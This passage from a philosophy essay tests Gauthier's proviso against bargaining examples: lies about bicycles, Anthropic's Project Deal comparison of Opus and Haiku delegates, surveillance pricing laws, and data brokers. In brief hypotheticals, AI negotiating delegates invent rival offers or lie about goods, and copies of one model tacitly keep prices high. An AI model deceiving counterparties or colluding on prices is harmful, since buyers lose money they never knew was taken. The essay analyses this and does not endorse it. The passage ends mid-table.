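In the third sale, the bicycle's only defect is a slipping gear, which leaves it worth 55 to him. She tells him the gears are perfect and charges 50. The bicycle is worse than the one he thought he was buying, but he still gains 5. If he had known about the gear, the concession rule would have set the price at 42.50 and he would have gained 12.50.

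The fourth sale is the same as the third, except that an honest seller across town is offering a sound bicycle for 50. The buyer thinks the two bicycles are equally good and buys the nearer one. He gains 5, but would have gained 20 from the honest seller. Had he known about the gear, he would have paid the nearer seller no more than 35, because at any higher price the sound bicycle would have been the better deal. The rule would then have set the price at 32.50, and he would have gained 22.50.

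| Sale | His gain | His gain if she had not been selling | His gain if he had known the truth | Does the proviso permit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hidden limit | 2 | 0 | 20 | Yes |
| 2. Cracked frame | −30 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 3. Slipping gear | 5 | 0 | 12.50 | Yes |
| 4. Slipping gear, honest seller nearby | 5 | 20 | 22.50 | No |

The proviso forbids the second and fourth sales because in each the seller gains 20 and leaves the buyer worse off than if the seller had not been there. In the third sale, the seller tells the same lie about the same gear at the same price as in the fourth. The two sales differ only in what another seller across town is offering.

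The fourth sale violates the proviso because the buyer ends up worse off than he would have been without her, not because she lies. If she cut the price to 35, he would gain 20 from the faulty bicycle, as much as he would have gained from the honest seller, and the proviso would let her go on lying about the gear. Now suppose she admits the fault, but the buyer has never heard of the other seller. They agree on 42.50 and he gains 12.50. Without her he would have kept looking, found the sound bicycle and gained 20. She has told him nothing false, but her presence leaves him 7.50 worse off.

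If only the buyer's own expectations count, a seller can comply with the proviso by keeping her customers ignorant of their alternatives, which would be a strange result for a rule against taking advantage. A defender could support that reading by pointing out that Gauthier speaks of the outcome you would "expect" in someone's absence, and this buyer expected nothing from a seller he didn't know about.

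### Taking away the person or the lie

The buyer of the bicycle with the slipping gear can complain that he would have done better if the seller had told him the truth. Gauthier's test doesn't count this complaint, because it compares the sale with the seller's absence, and without her there would have been no bicycle.

We could change the test and ask how the buyer would have fared if she had not deceived him. All four sales fail this test, because the deception costs him 18 in the first, 30 in the second, 7.50 in the third and 17.50 in the fourth. This test is much closer to how people ordinarily think about lies. The bread seller who invented a floor of $2.30 would also fail it if the buyer would otherwise have paid less.

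But removing a lie is harder than removing a person, because we have to decide what she would have said instead. If she had said nothing about the gears in the third sale, the buyer would probably have assumed they worked and paid 50 anyway, so compared with silence, the lie cost him nothing. It cost him 7.50 only if we compare it with her telling the truth, which assumes she owed him the truth. In the second sale she said nothing about the frame, so there is no lie to remove, and he has a complaint only if she had a duty to tell him about it.

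Gauthier had good reason to avoid building such duties into the baseline. He wanted to derive people's rights from the proviso, so he couldn't define worsening by what they already had a right to be told. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened without a particular act would also blur his distinction between worsening someone's situation and failing to better it. If we can remove the lie about the gear from the baseline, we can also remove the seller's refusal to go below 68. Every seller who refuses a lower price would then be worsening the situation of any buyer who wanted one.

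Comparing how someone fares with how they would have fared in the other person's absence is right for Gauthier's purposes, but it is too weak to protect anyone from being cheated out of part of a gain. The same weakness let the slave owner excuse himself by pointing to a worse owner nearby. Both pass the test because their victims would have been no better off without them.

### Could fully informed bargainers be deceived?

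Gauthier had little need to discuss lies, because he assumed ideal bargainers who know all the facts and so can't be deceived. In the theory of bargaining he sets out in the fifth chapter of *Morals by Agreement*, each person opens with the largest claim they could make and then makes concessions. That procedure works only if everyone knows how large those claims can be, so no one can bluff about their limit.

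The assumption also explains why the proviso applies to the starting point and not to the sale. A buyer who knows all the facts and is free to refuse will never accept less than he could get without the seller, so the only way to take advantage of him is to worsen his position before the sale, as the raiders and slave owners did. But if he can be mistaken about what he is buying, he may freely accept a sale that leaves him much worse off than he would have been without the seller.

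The concession rule doesn't protect against false figures either. In the first sale the buyer follows it exactly. The seller's figures leave a gain of 4 to share, and at a price of 68 each side appears to concede half of it. In fact he concedes 38/40 of his possible gain and she concedes 2/40 of hers. A delegate that invents a rival offer of 50 exploits the rule in the same way and gets a price of 60. The buyer still gains 10 and his own fallback is unchanged, so the sale passes the absence test. The fault lies in the seller's baseline, which includes an offer she doesn't have.

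We can therefore judge a real sale by asking what the two would have agreed if both had known the facts. They would have agreed on a price of 50 in the first sale, 42.50 in the third and 32.50 in the fourth, and they would not have made the second sale at all. The seller took more than this in all four, so by this standard every sale is unfair, including the two that the proviso permits.

The assumption doesn't rule out deceit, though. It describes people who can't be deceived, so it offers no guidance for a seller whose customer can be. As a standard, it also applies only to the price, not to any lies told in reaching it. If she claims that the bicycle is worth 45 to her and he claims that he will pay no more than 55, both are lying, but the price still comes out at exactly 50.

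Gauthier himself gives a different reason for honesty. Late in the fifth chapter he treats truth-telling, along with promise-keeping and fair dealing, as a practice that people would agree to because it lets them cooperate on terms that give each a roughly equal share of the benefit. Such an agreement is a better foundation for the rule against lying than the proviso is. Lies waste gains that both sides want. If the seller claims a limit of 55 and the buyer claims 50, they part without a deal, although a sale would have given them 40 to share. Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite a theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite which implies that when both limits are secret, no voluntary procedure can in general both make honesty each side's best policy and guarantee every worthwhile sale.

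That gives everyone a reason to want honesty from others, but a reason to be honest themselves only if liars lose partners. Gauthier's argument that they do relies on people being able to read one another's dispositions. In the experiments, the parties mostly couldn't do this. Each encounter was separate, and the side without information tended to trust the other too much. But anyone can test a delegate before dealing with it, which is hard to do with a person. A homeowner who knows that a contractor is using a model with a record of one lie for every two messages can ignore its claims about costs or hire somebody else. If such records were public and reliable, Gauthier's argument for truth-telling might work better for delegates than it does for people.

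### How the law treats the same sales

English law comes closer to comparing the buyer's position with what it would have been without the lie. A buyer who enters a contract because of a false statement of fact can usually cancel it, return the goods and recover his money. He does not have to show that the deal left him worse off, so the buyer in the third sale could hand back the bicycle even though he gained 5.

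If the seller lied knowingly, the buyer can also claim damages for deceit, which aim to put him where he would have been without the lie. In *Clef Aquitaine v Laporte* (2001), the Court of Appeal awarded such damages to a distributor that had made a profit under its contracts, because it would have obtained better prices without the lie. The third sale is almost identical to that case. The fourth resembles *East v Maurer* (1991), where the buyers of a hair salon recovered the profit they could have made from a different salon if the seller's lie had not led them to buy his.

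English law is more lenient about silence than the proviso is. A private seller who doesn't mention a cracked frame has generally done nothing unlawful, provided that she doesn't disguise the crack or tell a misleading half-truth. A business that sells to consumers has to supply goods of satisfactory quality, so it can't avoid liability by keeping quiet. The proviso applies equally to private sellers and businesses, since the buyer loses 30 whether the seller lies or says nothing, and whichever kind of seller it is.

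Hiding the limit, as in the first sale, usually breaks neither the law nor the proviso. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact, but under a comment on the rules, claims about what a client would accept don't ordinarily count as such statements, since negotiators don't take them at face value. Inventing a rival offer is riskier, and some American courts have treated it as fraud.

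Neither the proviso nor the right to cancel depends on whether the speaker knew the truth. Suppose the seller knows about the crack but tells her delegate only that the bicycle is in good condition. The delegate repeats this to the buyer, and nothing in its instructions suggests that it is false. A judge like the one Zhu and colleagues used, which checks each statement against the speaker's instructions, would record no lie. The buyer has still lost 30, and the seller has gained 20 from a sale he would have refused if her delegate had known about the crack.

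## Unequal models in Anthropic's Project Deal

A seller can also get the better of a buyer by having the better negotiator, without lying, threatening anyone or changing what the buyer wants. Most of us have bought something from a person who haggles better than we do, and few of us thought we had been cheated. The advantage is more worrying when it comes from a model that only one side has. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured what such an advantage was worth in a market for second-hand goods.

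### One office market, run four times

In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 volunteers from the staff of its San Francisco office. Each had a $100 budget, which the company paid out afterwards as a gift card, plus what they had earned and minus what they had spent. Claude, the company's language model, interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their delegate to behave. The delegates then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office's messaging system without consulting anyone.

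Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, with the same people and the same goods. In two runs, every delegate was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The volunteers didn't know how the runs differed. Only one run, an all-Opus one, was carried out for real. Its delegates made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then exchanged the actual goods, such as snowboards and ping-pong balls. The mixed runs were simulations, so nobody lost money by having Haiku.

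| What Anthropic measured | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling an item | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the model had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. By that standard, Opus users made more deals and got better prices, but weren't clearly more satisfied. The price effects are fairly large given that the median item cost $12 and the average was about $20.

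Anthropic's most striking example is a folding bicycle in poor condition. When Opus represented both sides, the seller's delegate suggested $75, the buyer's offered $55, and they agreed on $65. When Haiku represented the same seller, the same buyer paid $38. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $35 when Haiku did. Opus asked for $60 and several buyers bid the price up, while Haiku asked for $40 and a buyer talked it down. The average difference was about a tenth as large as in these two cases.

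Across all four runs, each person made an average of five or six deals per run. A Haiku user who did about $2.50 worse on each deal would have lost about $14 per run, as well as whatever she could have gained from two more deals.

The volunteers then looked at their results from all four runs and rated the fairness of each deal from 1, unfair to one party, to 7, unfair to the other. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people represented once by each model in the mixed runs, 17 preferred their Opus run and 11 their Haiku run, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic concluded that people with weaker delegates might not realise they were worse off. The fairness ratings are weak evidence for this, because if the ends of the scale stood for buyer and seller, the ratings of a Haiku user's bad purchases and bad sales would partly cancel out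 in the average. The satisfaction ratings don't have that problem, and they also support Anthropic's conclusion.

Gauthier expected unfair bargains to break down because the losers would stop keeping them. But if Anthropic is right, people can lose without knowing it, and then they have no reason to stop.

The exact figures warrant caution. The volunteers worked for Anthropic, which makes the models, and traded with colleagues in a market the company had not made especially competitive. Anthropic assigned models at random, but not trading partners, so the price effects may overstate Opus's haggling skill if it also found better opportunities. Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers, compared with $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 from the comparison of identical items, so much of it probably reflects which goods sold.

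Anthropic notes that Zhu, Sun, Nian and colleagues had reached similar conclusions about model size in 2025. But Project Deal compared only two models, both from Anthropic, and the company has since released stronger versions of Opus, including the ones used in the experiments on donations and grocery haggling. We therefore can't infer from Project Deal how large the gaps between current models are.

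### Worse than the other side, better than no sale

Anthropic doesn't report the lowest price the bicycle's seller would have accepted or the highest price its buyer would have paid. Suppose these limits were 30 and 70, as in the earlier examples. At 38, the seller gains 8 and the buyer gains 32. At 65, the seller gains 35 and the buyer gains 5. At either price, both do better than they would have if the other had not been there, so neither sale violates the proviso.

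Neither price follows from the concession rule, which gives 50. At 38 the seller concedes four fifths of her possible gain and the buyer only one fifth. Her complaint is therefore about how they divided the surplus, like that of the buyer whose seller held out for 69.

The proviso doesn't forbid the difference in the number of deals either. A weak delegate that finds no buyer has failed to better its principal's situation, but nobody has worsened it. If an Opus delegate outbids a Haiku delegate for a lamp, that is ordinary competition, like two buyers bidding for the bicycle.

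*Gauthier on Rights and Economic Rent* (1992) raises a doubt about this reasoning. Gauthier condemns the upstream polluter who trades, because the pollution improves his terms of trade at his neighbour's expense. But a strong, skilled castaway who trades with a weak and lazy one presumably also gets better terms because of his superior powers, which raises the question of why the proviso doesn't restrict his use of them. The best answer is that the polluter destroys fish his neighbour would have caught without him, whereas the skilled castaway takes nothing the other would have had alone, and without him there would be no trade.

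All this assumes that each delegate respects its principal's limits. In the run that counted, one volunteer's delegate bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. If the second snowboard is worth less to him than it cost, he is worse off than he would have been without the seller. In that case her profit came from his delegate's mistake, so the sale breaks the proviso, even though he had the stronger model and she did nothing underhand. Weaker models probably make more mistakes of this kind, as the oldest models did when they accepted contracts they could expect to lose money on.

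A principal can also break the proviso by keeping the stronger model from the other side. Suppose a firm buys the exclusive right to the best model. One of its suppliers then has to use a weaker model and earns 15 less from its other customers. The supplier gains only 8 from selling to the firm at a low price, so it is 7 worse off than it would have been without the firm. The firm has clearly taken advantage of the supplier, because it got the low price partly by depriving the supplier of a good delegate. If the supplier gained 20 from the sale instead, it would be 5 better off, and the proviso would permit the arrangement.

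### Equal delegates or none

Somebody who sells a bicycle for $38 when it could have fetched $65 will ask what she would have got if both sides had used the same model, or if she had haggled herself. She is unlikely to compare the $38 with having no buyer at all.

The first comparison is closer to Gauthier's theory of bargaining. His ideal bargainers are equally skilled, and two copies of one model are about as near to that as a real sale can come. It also matters surprisingly little which model both sides use. Moving both from Haiku to Opus adds $2.68 to the price and takes off $2.45, which leaves a difference of 23 cents. (This assumes that the two effects simply add up.)

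This standard is harder to justify to a principal with the better model. Gauthier assumed equal skill in an imaginary bargain, and that assumption gives a seller no obvious reason to give up an advantage in an actual sale. Lehning's complaint that Gauthier equalises only this talent also applies here.

A better justification appeals to mutual gain. The extra money an Opus seller gets comes from the buyer, so better haggling alone creates no value. Suppose the stronger model costs $1 more per deal. A trader who buys it gets a price about $2.50 better, whatever model the other side uses. But if both sides buy it, the price returns to roughly where it was and each is $1 poorer. This is the same problem as the earlier one about ten people and a public good. Self-interested traders would agree to use equal, cheap delegates if they could check which models the others used.

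That argument is weaker if the stronger model also finds worthwhile trades that the weaker one misses. The two extra deals per person might be such trades, in which case people might agree that everyone should have the stronger model. But Opus users may just have taken deals that Haiku users would otherwise have made, and we can't tell which happened by comparing people in the same market.

The other standard, what people would get by bargaining for themselves, protects anyone who is worse off because delegates arrived. Gauthier can't easily adopt it, because his absence test is based on how someone would fare if the other party were absent, not if the technology were, and how they were doing before doesn't count. The standard is most appealing where people have no real choice. If every buyer sends a delegate that deals only with other delegates, a seller who was good at haggling can no longer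 use a valuable skill.

But haggling between people is unequal too. A timid seller might have let the bicycle go for 35, while a forceful one might have got 60, so Haiku's 38 is an improvement for the timid seller. Judging delegates by what each person would have got alone preserves this inequality, because the forceful seller can then complain about getting 55 while the timid one can't complain about 36. The price that equal delegates would reach is a more defensible standard of fairness, since it doesn't reward anyone for being forceful.

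Anthropic had no group that haggled for themselves, so its results can't show whether Haiku users would have done better alone. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people with language models in a trading game. In groups of three, 216 people traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts of money to different players. Groups of models then played from the same starting positions. In the version with three kinds of chip, the people achieved 59% of the greatest possible joint gain and the better of the models achieved 62%. The people proposed trades that looked fairer, but other players turned them down more often. The models made more generous offers, which other models usually accepted.

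The people and the models never played each other, so the game shows how much each kind of group gains in total, not how a person would fare against a delegate. The two models also date from 2024. Qian and colleagues mention another experiment by Imas and others in which people wrote instructions for delegates, and the results varied more than when people negotiated with one another. Together these findings weakly suggest that delegates could leave the average person about as well off as before and some people considerably worse off.

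### Is a rented model one of its user's own powers?

Gauthier's proviso is meant to protect people who use their own abilities. He says that a person alone may expect to use "his own powers but not theirs" (p. 209 of his book, quoted by Hubin and Lambeth). Continuing to use her own powers among other people does not in itself better a person's situation, whereas using other people's powers does. A naturally gifted haggler uses her own powers in this sense.

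The proviso compares two people at a time. A seller who rents a model would still have it if this buyer did not exist, so she is not using the buyer's powers. She is using the developer's powers, and the developer has agreed to this for a fee. Her model is therefore something she has paid for, like the bicycle, and she may bring it to the bargain if she and the developer acquired it fairly. She would not have the model if she were alone in the world, but she would not have a lawyer either, and nobody thinks that hiring a lawyer takes advantage of the other side.

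The developer's part is less clear, because language models learn to bargain largely from what other people have written. Gauthier's argument assumes that using someone's powers interferes with her own use of them. Hubin and Lambeth challenge this with the example of Dr. Demento, who puts people into a trance and makes them work in his laboratory at night. His drug rests their bodies so well that they need no sleep, and they never find out. Hubin and Lambeth suggest Gauthier would reply that the victims prefer not to be used this way, and are worse off by that measure even if they feel no different.

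Training a model on someone's writing leaves her as able to write as before. But if she objects, Gauthier would probably reply that she is worse off too, and the developer has gained from work that would not exist without her. So the developer may have violated the proviso, but only toward writers who object. A principal who then rents the model is in a similar position to A's son, who collected 25 units a year that his father had first taken by force.

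### The hockey player's pay and the developer's fee

Gauthier allows people to use a scarce talent but not to keep everything it earns. His example, around page 272 of *Morals by Agreement*, is the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. *Are Chamberlain and Gretzky entitled to their earnings?* (Baião, 2014) explains that fans will pay much more to watch Gretzky than it would take to get him to play, because nobody else plays like him. Gauthier calls the difference rent. Gretzky has a right to the least amount that would induce him to play as well as he does, but not to the rent, which depends on how scarce his talent is and how much other people want to see it.

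On this view, rent is part of what people gain by cooperating, and they should divide it by the concession rule. Gauthier adds that taking the rent must not change what Gretzky chooses to do or reduce what society produces.

If this argument applies to a scarce model, it applies mainly to the developer. Suppose the model improves a principal's result by $2.50 a deal, roughly as Opus did. Suppose also that the developer charges $2 a deal for the model and spends 50 cents supplying it. The principal gains 50 cents and the developer collects $1.50 in rent. If other developers offer equally good models, competition pushes the fee towards 50 cents and the rent disappears. The principal's advantage soon disappears too, because the other side can now afford the same model.

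Gretzky's fans get an evening of hockey that they value more than the ticket price, whereas the buyer who pays $2.50 extra for a lamp gets the same lamp. The case for sharing the gain is therefore stronger for the model than for Gretzky.

Whether the principal's own gain is also rent depends on the definition. *Gauthier on Rights and Economic Rent* points out that Gauthier uses two: a wider one, which covers any return above the cost of supply, and a narrower one, which covers only returns that come from scarcity. A seller who would take 30 for her bicycle and gets 65 collects 35 in rent by the wider definition, even if similar bicycles are plentiful and the buyer just doesn't know how little she would accept. By the narrower definition, only the part due to the scarcity of her AI model could count.

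The narrower definition is better because the wider one counts every seller's gain as rent. It also helps answer an objection by the philosopher G. A. Cohen, which Baião reports. Cohen argued that if the social origin of rent justifies taxing it, then virtually all income can be taxed for the same reason, since consumer demand gives nearly everything its value. Gauthier can reply that he would tax only payments due to scarcity and would leave people enough to make their work worthwhile.

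Rent can also help decide who gets a scarce worker. *Gauthier on Rights and Economic Rent* supposes that Wilt Chamberlain, the basketball player in a famous example of Nozick's, would play anywhere for $30,003. If several cities can pay that much, the usual way to settle which one gets him is for them to bid higher. Deciding who gets a model is less of a problem, because a developer with enough computer chips can run copies for everyone at once.

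Gauthier's condition about production is more of a problem, because developers build new models partly in the hope of earning rent from them. He would count the cost of developing a talent as part of the cost of supply, and for a model this should include some of the money spent on failed attempts. Baião doubts that anyone could measure even Gretzky's rent. A developer's rent would be at least as hard to measure, because its research costs are spread over many uses besides haggling.

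### Rivals who mind coming second

The proviso permits the use of superior skill in these cases only because the people involved care about what they get and not about who gets more. Hubin and Lambeth's two rival farmers care who does better, so the proviso stops the better one from farming as well as he can.

Suppose the bicycle's buyer feels the same way. At 65 he gains 5 and the seller gains 35. If annoyance reduces his welfare by a quarter of a unit for every unit by which her gain exceeds his, the gap of 30 reduces it by 7.50. He ends up 2.50 worse off than without her, so the sale now breaks the proviso. The highest permissible price is about 63. It would be about 57 if he minded the gap as much as losing his own money, and would fall to 50 only if he cared only about rank. In a sale, then, the loser's envy limits the gain from superior skill but rarely eliminates it.

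The objection is stronger when the rivals don't trade with each other. Suppose two colleagues each sell a bicycle to somebody else, and the one represented by Opus gets more for hers. If she enjoys being ahead and he hates being behind, any lead breaks the proviso, because he has gained nothing from her that could make up for being behind.

Hubin and Lambeth extend the point by imagining two castaways on separate islands, one energetic and one lazy, who never learn of each other's existence. Both would like to be better off than somebody else. By working hard, the energetic one makes the lazy one worse off and so breaks the proviso, because Gauthier counts whether people's preferences are satisfied even if they never find out. By the same reasoning, a Haiku user who would hate to do worse than her colleagues is worse off even if she rated all her deals as fair.

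Hubin and Lambeth discuss the economist Robert Frank's argument that better-off people should compensate the worse-off, who give them someone to feel superior to. They reply that this has little appeal for the castaways, and that where it does seem plausible, our belief probably depends on the social ties between the people involved.

Gauthier answers that the proviso applies only under "individual utility maximization and mutual unconcern". Hubin and Lambeth object that a bargain based on this assumption gives people who do care about rank no reason to accept its terms. They report that Narveson thinks the vast majority of people don't care about rank, and they disagree. Project Deal's volunteers, at least, weren't indifferent to each other. One asked his delegate to be nice because he would be trading with coworkers and didn't want them to think of him as a haggler.

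Mutual unconcern is easier to defend as a rule about which complaints should count. If envy counted, the buyer who minds a little could insist on 63, and one who minded twice as much could insist on 60. Everyone would have a reason to claim more envy than they felt, and nobody could check. A delegate can follow the rule by considering only the goods and the money. But Gauthier wanted to start from people's actual preferences, so he would need a further argument for leaving some of those preferences out.

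## Prices set from a buyer's personal data

A seller with an ordinary model can still get a high price if she knows the most the buyer will pay. Gauthier's ideal bargainers know each other's limits and agree on 50 for the bicycle. But a shop may know that a buyer would pay up to 70 while the buyer knows nothing about the shop's costs. It can then ask for 68 and refuse to haggle. The refusal matters because language models that haggled over groceries in a study by Miceli-Barone and colleagues got less than half the gain, even when only they were given both limits.

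The shop gains this advantage before the bargain by recording what the buyer does, so it seems the proviso should keep it out of the starting point.

### Estimating what one person will pay

A shop has to estimate a buyer's limit from what similar people did, because nobody can look it up. Its system records where a visitor lives, what he has bought before and how he moves around the site. It finds earlier visitors who resemble him and works out how many of them bought at each price. Then it picks the price with the highest expected profit, which is the profit on a sale multiplied by the chance of making one.

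Suppose the bicycle costs the shop 30. One visitor always pays for fast delivery and never compares prices, while another sorts every page by lowest price. In this invented example, the shop would charge the first visitor 68 and the second 50.

| Price | Chance that the hurried visitor buys | Expected profit | Chance that the careful visitor buys | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 19.00 | 70% | 14.00 |
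| 60 | 85% | 25.50 | 30% | 9.00 |
| 68 | 75% | 28.50 | 10% | 3.80 |
| 75 | 20% | 9.00 | 2% | 0.90 |

The shop will sometimes ask too much and lose a sale, but it can expect 42.50 from these two visitors, compared with 34.50 if it charged both 60, the best single price in the table.

In July 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered eight companies that supply such systems to provide information. Its staff published early findings from six of them, including Mastercard and McKinsey, in January 2025 (FTC 2025). Some systems set prices for whole groups of stores, while others decided which individuals got a discount. They could take account of how far someone scrolled down a page or whether they highlighted a product's name with the mouse. Some suppliers designed tools for firms that sell to other firms, which could produce a price for a negotiation within milliseconds. A seller's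 AI delegate could use such a tool with little change to it.

A shop can also charge people different amounts without changing the listed price. In one of the staff's examples, a pharmacy sends discount codes to occasional customers but not to regular ones, because it expects the regulars to buy anyway.

That example is hypothetical, like most of the others, so the study is better evidence of what the systems can do than of what shops do with them. Some suppliers denied that their tools set individual prices. Several claimed to raise clients' revenue by 2–5%, and several to raise margins by 1–4%. Even a 4% margin gain would be worth only about 2 on a bicycle that sells for 50, although differences between customers can be much larger than an average suggests.

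Ferguson (2025) complained in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that the FTC's outgoing majority had rushed the findings out. The FTC, which he now chairs, still calls the extent of personalized pricing "not well understood" in *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026).

### Disclosure in New York and bans elsewhere

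New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, which took effect in November 2025, applies to businesses that use an algorithm and a consumer's personal data to set that consumer's price. Proskauer's *Your Data, Your Price* quotes the notice they must display: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Data Protection Report's *New York's algorithmic pricing law* (2025) explains that personal data includes anything a business could reasonably link to a particular consumer or device.

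A business that leaves out the notice risks a penalty of up to $1,000 each time. According to Fenwick's *Surveillance Pricing Under Scrutiny*, the state's attorney general doesn't have to prove that the violation harmed anyone. A federal court upheld the act against a free speech challenge, and The Fashion Law's *Algorithmic Pricing on Notice* reports that the court found the notice "plainly factual". The shop may still charge 68 if it displays the notice.

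The FTC proposes a similar approach nationwide, since Congress hasn't given it the power to ban personalised prices. Where people expect everyone to see the same price, it would treat hidden personalisation as probably unfair or deceptive. Sellers would have to disclose what the personalisation is based on and which types of data they use. The Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *FTC Targets Undisclosed Personalized Pricing Practices* (2026) still described the statement as a draft on December 2.

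Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, reports that New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland have gone further and passed bans on surveillance pricing, and that New York's City Council voted 44 to 5 for one in November. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *New York City Passes Personalized Pricing Law* (2026) explains that the city's ban takes effect a year after the mayor signs it and will let customers ask what personal data a business considered in setting a price. New York's legislature passed a similar statewide bill in June, but the governor had not signed it by late November.

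There is still little public evidence of the practice. Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing* quotes the City Council, which cites an investigation that found price differences of up to 23% during experiments on a grocery delivery platform. People paid different prices, but a platform can run such experiments by assigning prices at random, without any data about the shopper. Smalley also reports that in October the FTC ordered nine companies, including Uber and Walmart, to explain how they use personal data in pricing. Their answers should be better evidence than anything available so far.

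### People who never notice

One could object to collecting the data at all, whatever the shop later charges. The shop gains from a visitor's presence because it can't watch him if he isn't there, but it is less clear that watching him makes him worse off. Most people don't notice that they are being watched, and the FTC cites a 2023 survey in which 67% of Americans said they understood little or nothing about what companies do with their data.

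Dr. Demento's victims, who work in his laboratory in a trance, never notice anything either. Hubin and Lambeth suggest Gauthier would probably reply that the victims are still worse off, because they would prefer that nobody used them like this.

The reply also applies to a visitor who dislikes being watched. Suppose he would pay 3 to prevent it. If he buys the bicycle for 68, he gains 2 on the sale but loses 3 from the watching, so he is 1 worse off than if the shop did not exist. The highest price the proviso permits is therefore 67. A visitor who looks around and leaves without buying is 3 worse off. If the shop uses the record of his visit to set prices for other people, it gains from something that made him worse off, which the proviso forbids.

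The more someone dislikes being watched, the more protection they get, and someone who doesn't mind gets none. Hubin and Lambeth accept the parallel result for Dr. Demento. They think it is unclear whether he would wrong people who didn't object.

But counting everyone's dislikes gives the wrong result in other cases. Hubin and Lambeth imagine Ellen, whose former partner Todd hates the idea of her becoming a body builder. Todd has left on a spaceship and will never return or hear what she does. Ellen takes up body building partly to spite him. By the measure that condemns Dr. Demento, she has bettered her situation by worsening Todd's, yet she plainly has a right to do what she likes with her own body.

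Personal data includes cases of both kinds. A customer may hate that a shopkeeper remembers what he bought last year, but the shopkeeper's memory is his own, just as Ellen's body is hers. Secretly tracking the customer across websites is closer to what Dr. Demento does. The customer might dislike both equally, so to judge which one wrongs him, we would need to know what he has a right to control.

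### The broker and the shop

Now suppose the buyer is indifferent to being watched, so only the price matters. At a price of 68 he gains 2, and without the shop he would gain nothing, so the proviso permits the sale. It also permits any other price below his limit when he has no better alternative.

The verdict is different for a data broker, a firm that collects information about people and sells it. Suppose a shop would have charged 50, but a broker sells the shop the buyer's limit for 5, and the shop raises its price to 68. The sale cuts the buyer's gain from 20 to 2 and earns the broker 5 that it could not have earned without him. The shop paid because it could use the information against him, so the broker has broken the proviso, even though it never dealt with him and the shop got most of the benefit.

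If another broker holds the same record, the broker can argue that the shop would have bought the information elsewhere if it had refused to sell, and the buyer would still have paid 68. The slave owner whose slaves would otherwise have belonged to someone worse has the same defence. The broker can use it even if the other broker is no worse.

Hubin and Lambeth say it is very difficult to determine when someone can justify an act by showing that another person would have done much the same, and they leave the question open. The answer matters a great deal for prices set from personal data, because sellers can copy the data as often as they like.

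### Five shops and one price

Suppose five shops sell the same bicycle. They all hold the same data about the buyer and charge him 68. If none of them used the data, they would charge 50.

| What we imagine away | Price he pays | His gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68 | 2 |
| Any one of the shops | 68 | 2 |
| All five shops | No bicycle for sale | 0 |
| The use of the data | 50 | 20 |

If the shop the buyer uses were absent, he would pay 68 at another, so none of the five shops has individually worsened his situation. But he pays 18 more than he would if none of them used his data.

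The proviso gives a stranger result if the shops start using the data one after another. When only one shop charges 68 and the buyer goes there, he is 18 worse off than if it had been closed and he had gone to another. The proviso forbids that sale. It also forbids the same sale by the second, third and fourth shops, as long as he would otherwise have bought from one that still charged 50. Once the fifth shop also charges 68, the proviso permits all five to do so.

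A rule against taking advantage shouldn't become easier to satisfy as more people take advantage. The result also means a delegate can't apply the proviso by looking only at its own sale, because whether that sale satisfies the proviso depends on what every other seller is doing.

The five-shop example needs some reason for the price to stay at 68, since any shop could charge 67 and win the customer. The FTC expects competition to limit personalised prices in the vast majority of cases. It also cites research by Andrew Rhodes and Jidong Zhou, who found that consumers can be worse off when only some firms personalise prices than when all or none do. In a market like that, the fifth shop might make consumers better off by personalising its prices too, presumably because every shop would then compete for each buyer individually.

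### When the sellers' delegates are copies

Delegates built on the same few models could provide that reason. Copies of one model are likely to make similar estimates of a buyer's limit when they have the same records and similar instructions. The shops would then arrive at about 68 without communicating.

Copies of the same model may also be less inclined to undercut one another. If all five shops charge 68 and each is equally likely to get the customer, each has an expected profit of 38 divided by five, or 7.60. A shop that cut its price to 67 would get the customer for certain and earn 37, provided the others didn't match the cut. If they matched it at once, the shop would again have one chance in five and an expected profit of only 7.40. A delegate that expects the others to match will therefore stay at 68. It has more reason to expect this if the other sellers use the same model, since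 they will probably respond as it would.

This is a prediction about how such delegates would behave, and the FTC's study supports only a small part of it. The six suppliers together had at least 250 clients, so many sellers already depended on a few pricing firms. But clients often supplied their own customer data, and the staff did not report that different clients charged a given person the same price. Shops also have different costs and amounts of stock. A delegate whose principal urgently needs to clear a warehouse may well cut its price even if it expects the others to follow.

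A buyer's own delegate could also break the pattern. It can ask five shops for prices in a few seconds, without revealing whose delegate it is, and tell each that the lowest offer wins. That helps only if at least one seller responds by lowering its price.

### How long is the seller absent?

Whether a seller violates the proviso also depends on how long we imagine the seller to have been absent. Hubin and Lambeth raise this problem for the proviso generally, and it is especially serious when a seller spends years gathering data before making a sale.

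Suppose an online store has recorded the buyer's browsing for three years and sold the records to the only other bicycle shop in his area. Both now charge him 68. Suppose also that the store brought cheap bicycles to the area ten years ago, and that without the store the other shop would have to charge 75.

| How long the store is absent | What he does without it | His gain without it | Does the proviso permit the store's sale at 68? |
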